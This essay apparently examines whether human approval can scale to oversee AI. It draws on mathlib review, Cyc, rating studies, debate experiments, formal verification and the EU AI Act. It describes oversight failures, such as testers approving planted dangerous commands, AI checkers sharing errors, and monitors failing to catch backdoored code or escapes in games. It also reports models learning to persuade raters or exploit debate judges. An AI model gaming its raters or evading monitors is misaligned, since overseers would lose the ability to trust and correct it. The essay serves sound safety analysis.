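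Reviewers spend most of their time on other questions: whether a theorem is general enough, whether it fits the rest of the library, whether others can maintain the code, and whether mathlib wants it at all. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes this human review as the bottleneck on the library's growth. Maintainers and reviewers often start with requests marked "easy", which generally change no more than 25 lines. This clears more requests per hour but leaves the difficult ones waiting.

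mathlib does not ban AI. Contributors have to name the tools they used and explain how, because tools make different mistakes from people and reviewers can then look for them. They also have to understand and vouch for all of the code. The guide states that, as of March 2026, AI-written code fell short of the library's standards "by a large margin", and that a contribution from someone unwilling to learn Lean takes more of the maintainers' effort than it is worth. AI has become much better at proving theorems since then, but a proof of a hard theorem can still be poor library code.

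Xie and colleagues built a test of whether AI could take over some of this reviewing. It asks language models and coding agents to judge which past mathlib pull requests were ready to merge. A model that did well could help reviewers sort the queue, but it would also learn the reviewers' habits, including any tendency to favor familiar names or small changes. Agreeing with past decisions also doesn't show that a model would detect a flawed definition that the reviewers missed. Testing that would require planting flawed definitions, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands.

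Another option is to give AI-written proofs their own library. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, supports a proposal for a shared repository that would accept any contribution that passes automatic checks, with no human review, so that people can spend their time on mathlib. Every theorem in it would follow from its definitions, but anyone who wanted to rely on one would have to read the statement and the definitions first. Users would therefore do the reviewing instead of maintainers, and only for the theorems they needed.

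## What this means for alignment schemes that rely on human approval

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Several of its proposals depend on a person approving something, but they ask for very different judgments:

| Scheme | What a person judges | How often | Closest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Whether an agent may take a particular step | Up to hundreds of times a day | Claude Code's permission requests, Wikidata's bot approvals |
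| Rating answers for training | Whether an answer is accurate or good | Once or more per sampled answer | MEDLINE's curators checking drafts |
| Auditing specifications and world models | Whether formal statements match reality and people's intentions | Once per statement, and again after changes | Cyc, theorem statements in Lean |
| Debate and AI critics | Which argument or criticism is right | Once per disputed answer | Doctors who see an AI's diagnosis and its sources |

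The comparison with expert-system projects has limits. A model trained on approval may learn to look right, an agent may do things that nobody can undo, and an AI checker may share the errors of the AI it checks.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents already ask people for approval, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. One response is to ask less often. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that agents change code freely and that an accountable person make the final call only when a change would alter a recorded design decision or an agreement between parts of the system.

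Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a day and 20 of them alter a decision. At ten minutes each, a person can review those 20 in a little over three hours and skip the routine changes. Wikidata's editors save time in a similar way when they approve a bot's task instead of each edit. But something has to pick out the 20, and if software does this and classes one of them as routine, nobody reviews it.

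The company also has to be willing to spend the three hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Extra capacity doesn't necessarily close the gap, because cost or negligence can lead an organization to skip reviews it could have done.

Mistakes in the older projects were usually reversible. Wikidata's editors could ask for Phenobot's changes to be undone, and UniProt's curators could revise a bad rule. But if an agent publishes a password or deletes the only copy of a file, no later review can fix it. Reviewing a sample of such actions afterward can measure the damage but not prevent it.

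Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a formula for the extreme case, in which one failure of oversight means permanent loss of control. If each test of oversight fails with probability p, and tests come at intervals of τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ).

If the chance of failure is 1% every month, the chance of getting through without a failure falls to one half after 69 months. Halving the monthly chance of failure, or facing the risk half as often, would double that time. This assumes that the chance of failure stays constant, which is doubtful if the AI keeps improving.

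A project could therefore require human approval for actions that nobody can undo, and let the rest proceed while reviewers check a sample. A shorter queue would put less pressure on reviewers to approve proposals without reading them. Deciding which actions need approval is hard, because steps that are harmless individually can together have an irreversible effect. For example, an agent might copy confidential data to a folder that another program publishes every night.

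### Rating answers for training

Developers also ask people to rate a sample of a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. One rating can influence many later answers, much as one approved rule in UniProt applies to many proteins. Unlike a UniProt curator, who can read the rule, a rater can't see what the model will learn from a rating.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Without AI help, each person rated about 25 sentences an hour, so rating a million sentences once would take about 20 person-years. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, majority votes 80.6%, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%.

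The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the most common one. For 280 of the 1,918 sentences, confidence was 62% or less. People judged 71.3% of these correctly, and the AI 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made them rely on the AI too much.

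This is good evidence that people can usefully handle exceptions. However, the figures imply that the AI made about 125 mistakes in the 1,638 sentences that it judged confidently and no rater checked. That is about three-quarters of the roughly 167 mistakes that remained in the best arrangement. The answers treated as correct also came from careful human raters, so the experiment could not count mistakes that careful people make too.

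As raters gained practice, the search results stopped helping them, and the more directive kinds of help began to make them less accurate. A company that tested its rating tool only once, with new raters, could easily miss this.

Training on ratings can also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Suppose a model can answer hard questions in two styles (the figures are invented). In a plain style, it is right 80% of the time, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. In a confident style with impressive references, it is right only 60% of the time, but raters approve 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Overall, they approve 78% of the plain answers and 89% of the confident ones. Training for approval would favor the confident style, even though its answers are wrong twice as often.

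Jain and colleagues warn of this risk when models can do things that people cannot evaluate. The older records contain little evidence about it. Developers can check for it by revisiting rated answers once the truth is known, for example after someone has run the code or a forecast has come due. If approval rises while accuracy on those answers falls, the model is learning to persuade.

### Auditing a model of the world

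*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people judge the assumptions behind an AI's behavior instead of its individual outputs. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

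For an AI that balances a power grid, the specification might limit the yearly chance of overloading a line. The world model would describe how lines, generators and demand behave. Software could check the proof, as Lean does, but people would still have to decide whether the model and the specification were right.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank several ways of producing each part. In one of the safer options for world models, human experts fully audit the model, even if machine learning helped create it. In one of the safer options for specifications, an AI assembles them from components that people have audited.

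At Cyc's later average of 8 minutes per assertion, auditing a world model with a million statements would take 67 person-years. If auditors had to find evidence for each statement, INTERNIST-1's rate of two hours per statement would be a better guide, and the audit would take about 1,000 person-years. Both rates include the time spent writing the statements, so checking alone should be quicker. But checking for a safety proof could take longer than checking for Cyc, because the proof has to hold in unusual cases as well as the ordinary ones Cyc's assertions had to cover.

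A world model can include its own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven specification will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 99% sure over 1,000 steps, ε must be no more than about one in 100,000. Somebody has to justify that bound on ε, and experts' approval of the model doesn't do so.

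In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the approach has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes a related proposal to require DNA-synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't yet know enough about the human body to prove this, so an auditor would often have no finding to look up.

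A similar argument appears in the comments on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A program might send a distant database server a series of harmless-looking requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the world model would need to include the bug.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every plan for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This helps because people can test and correct explicit assumptions. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This second argument is less reassuring, because people may be unable to read an accurate model.

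They acknowledge that this may be true of models of human behavior. They propose listing a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. A broad range is easier to audit because it doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behavior correctly, but it leaves fewer useful actions that anyone can prove safe.

Some supporters now emphasize narrower goals. In the comments on Dickson's critique, Steve Omohundro focuses on infrastructure designed from the start to be verifiable. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds work on the approach, has also moved toward narrower goals. Its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) suggests a formally verified firewall as a demonstration. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely by May 2026.

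A firewall requires a much smaller world model than an AI that advises doctors, so people have a better chance of auditing it properly. Ammann's program is also developing tools that show auditors edge cases and counterexamples, which could save a lot of reading. For instance, a tool that showed 5 and 11 counting as "twins" in the faulty Lean version of the twin prime conjecture would have exposed the mistake at once.

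### Checking a language model against Cyc

Lenat, Cyc's founder, hoped that knowledge people had already checked could help them judge what language models produce. He and Marcus suggest that Cyc could reject a model's false claims and that the model could propose new assertions for Cyc. Cyc would first test whether it could already prove or disprove each proposed assertion.

Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into logic, and its translation had the date touching the object. They thought Cyc might still be able to repair such output. Current models write formal languages much better, so translation is now a smaller obstacle.

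The test would not solve a more basic problem, which is that people would still have to review the proposals that could add the most. Those are the proposals that Cyc can neither prove nor disprove. A proposal that it can prove adds little, and one that it can disprove is either wrong or an exception to a rule.

Cyc may be more useful for explaining a claim than for deciding whether it is true. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it searched for chains of cause and effect that could account for statistical links between mutations and diseases. These chains implied further effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, that could be checked against patient records. A reviewer could then judge the explanation by new evidence rather than by how plausible it sounded.

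Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough. Outsiders have also had trouble examining it. Marcus thinks the biggest problem from an academic perspective is that Cyc is proprietary, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adds that Cyc is complex and was met with little enthusiasm outside the company. A knowledge base that few people can inspect is a poor basis for public trust in another system.

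### Debate and AI critics

People may need help judging claims they could not check alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. An AI critic looks for flaws in one answer. People or models can also judge each step of an AI's reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that step-by-step judging suits mathematics, where a step often has a checkable answer, better than open-ended work. It considers it too early to rank the methods for real agents.

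*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, in experiments with 507 people. Before reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, 41.3% of judges chose the right statement from a pair. Afterward 57.6% did. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

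Debate clearly helped, but judges still chose the wrong statement 42% of the time afterward, compared with 50% for random guessing. They had started out less accurate than random guessing because many held a mistaken belief about the subject. A weighted combination of several judges' votes did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also tested judges on a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this could easily have been chance.

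In another experiment, people who could question an AI improved on their first answers but still did worse than the AI alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could discuss each question with GPT-3.5, which had originally answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and they knew it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% on their own to 71% after the conversation, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's original answer.

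People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the AI's original answer was wrong, and in 20 of those 72 the AI had changed its answer during the conversation. The overall score implies that people also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the AI had originally answered correctly. The AI was originally right three times as often as it was wrong, so people lost more right answers than they gained.

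Reading arguments for both answers first made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, though it did not significantly improve their overall score. In a second study, people who researched GPT-4's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A current model would make fewer mistakes on such questions than these older ones, which would give people even less reason to overrule it and fewer chances to learn when they should.

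Results for AI judges also vary. On claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges imitating particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

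AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that they can also invent flaws. If most criticisms are groundless, reviewers may start to dismiss them, as doctors dismiss drug alerts. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another, debate training reduced reward exploitation compared with ordinary AI feedback.

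Engels and colleagues studied what happens as the supervised AI pulls ahead of its supervisor. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player should win about one game in 11. The players were all AI models:

| Game | What the supervisor had to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
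| Backdoor code | Find a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate only appeared to do best, because guessing would give 50%. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. These estimates come from curves fitted to simple games. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked; the faults that worked were no harder to find. The result is still a reason not to assume that a method will keep working because it works on today's models.

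### When two checkers make the same mistake

Two AI checkers that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues multiply failure rates this way, with the same condition. If both checkers miss the same errors, adding the second achieves nothing.

Suppose an AI makes 20,000 errors a year:

| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Share of errors both miss | Errors that get through |
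|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 200 |
| 30% | 3% | 600 |
| 60% | 6% | 1,200 |
| 100% | 10% | 2,000 |

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

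The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the same as the overlap in the table. Agreement on wrong answers makes an AI judge less useful. Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong and the judge answers half of them correctly. If the judge's own wrong answers matched the model's only by chance, it would approve about 17 of the model's 100 answers. At 60% agreement it approves 30, so its detection rate falls from 83% to 70%.

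A less accurate checker can be the better one to add if it misses fewer of the errors that the first checker missed. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, adding a person who misses 30%, independently of the first checker, would leave 3% of all errors undetected. Adding an AI that misses only 10% overall, but 60% of those the first checker missed, would leave 6%. In the fact-checking experiment, people helped because their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

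Human reviewers' mistakes aren't always independent of an AI checker's. Anthropic's testers were even less likely to refuse a dangerous command when the automated classifier had missed it. A project can measure this overlap by seeding errors on purpose, but it needs plenty of them. The first checker would miss about ten out of 100, which is too few to judge the second checker by, but about 100 out of 1,000.

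### What EU law will ask of human overseers

The EU AI Act's Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names.

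Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the trial in Pakistan, physicians whose AI training had covered critical evaluation still did much worse when some of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of requiring providers to enable this awareness. Article 14 of the Act sets no minimum detection rate, though a company could use seeded errors to show its oversight was effective.

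A stricter rule requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification made by some biometric systems before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because two people who each miss 30% of false matches will together miss 9% if their errors are independent, but 30% if the second simply follows the first.

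These duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments delaying the rules for high-risk systems were in force by late July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from December 2, 2027, to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

### Why defenders would keep human approval

Human review of AI work can deter carelessness as well as catch errors, even if the review is occasional. Suppose reviewers read a random 3% of an operator's submissions and catch 60% of the bad ones they read. A single bad submission has a 1.8% chance of being caught, but an operator who makes 100 bad submissions has an 84% chance of being caught at least once.

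That could matter a great deal to someone who would lose permission to run a bot, but it affects an AI model only if its developers respond by retraining or withdrawing it. It also doesn't protect against a single disastrous action, which would go through 98% of the time.

Approval also makes somebody responsible. A manager who must approve a system has a reason to ask for tests, and anyone the system harms knows whom to hold to account. But a person with eight seconds per decision and no realistic way to refuse can only take the blame. The mathlib project handles this better by requiring contributors to understand and vouch for all the code they submit, so the person responsible has had a chance to examine it.

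The best argument for relying on human approval may be that human judgments are useful as training data. MEDLINE's neural indexer learned from millions of articles that people had indexed, and the library later had too few new examples to train it on new headings. A small amount of careful review can therefore improve many decisions that nobody reviews. But when reviewers rubber-stamp a model's answers, they label its mistakes as correct, and the next model learns them. Reviewers can avoid this by judging a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer.
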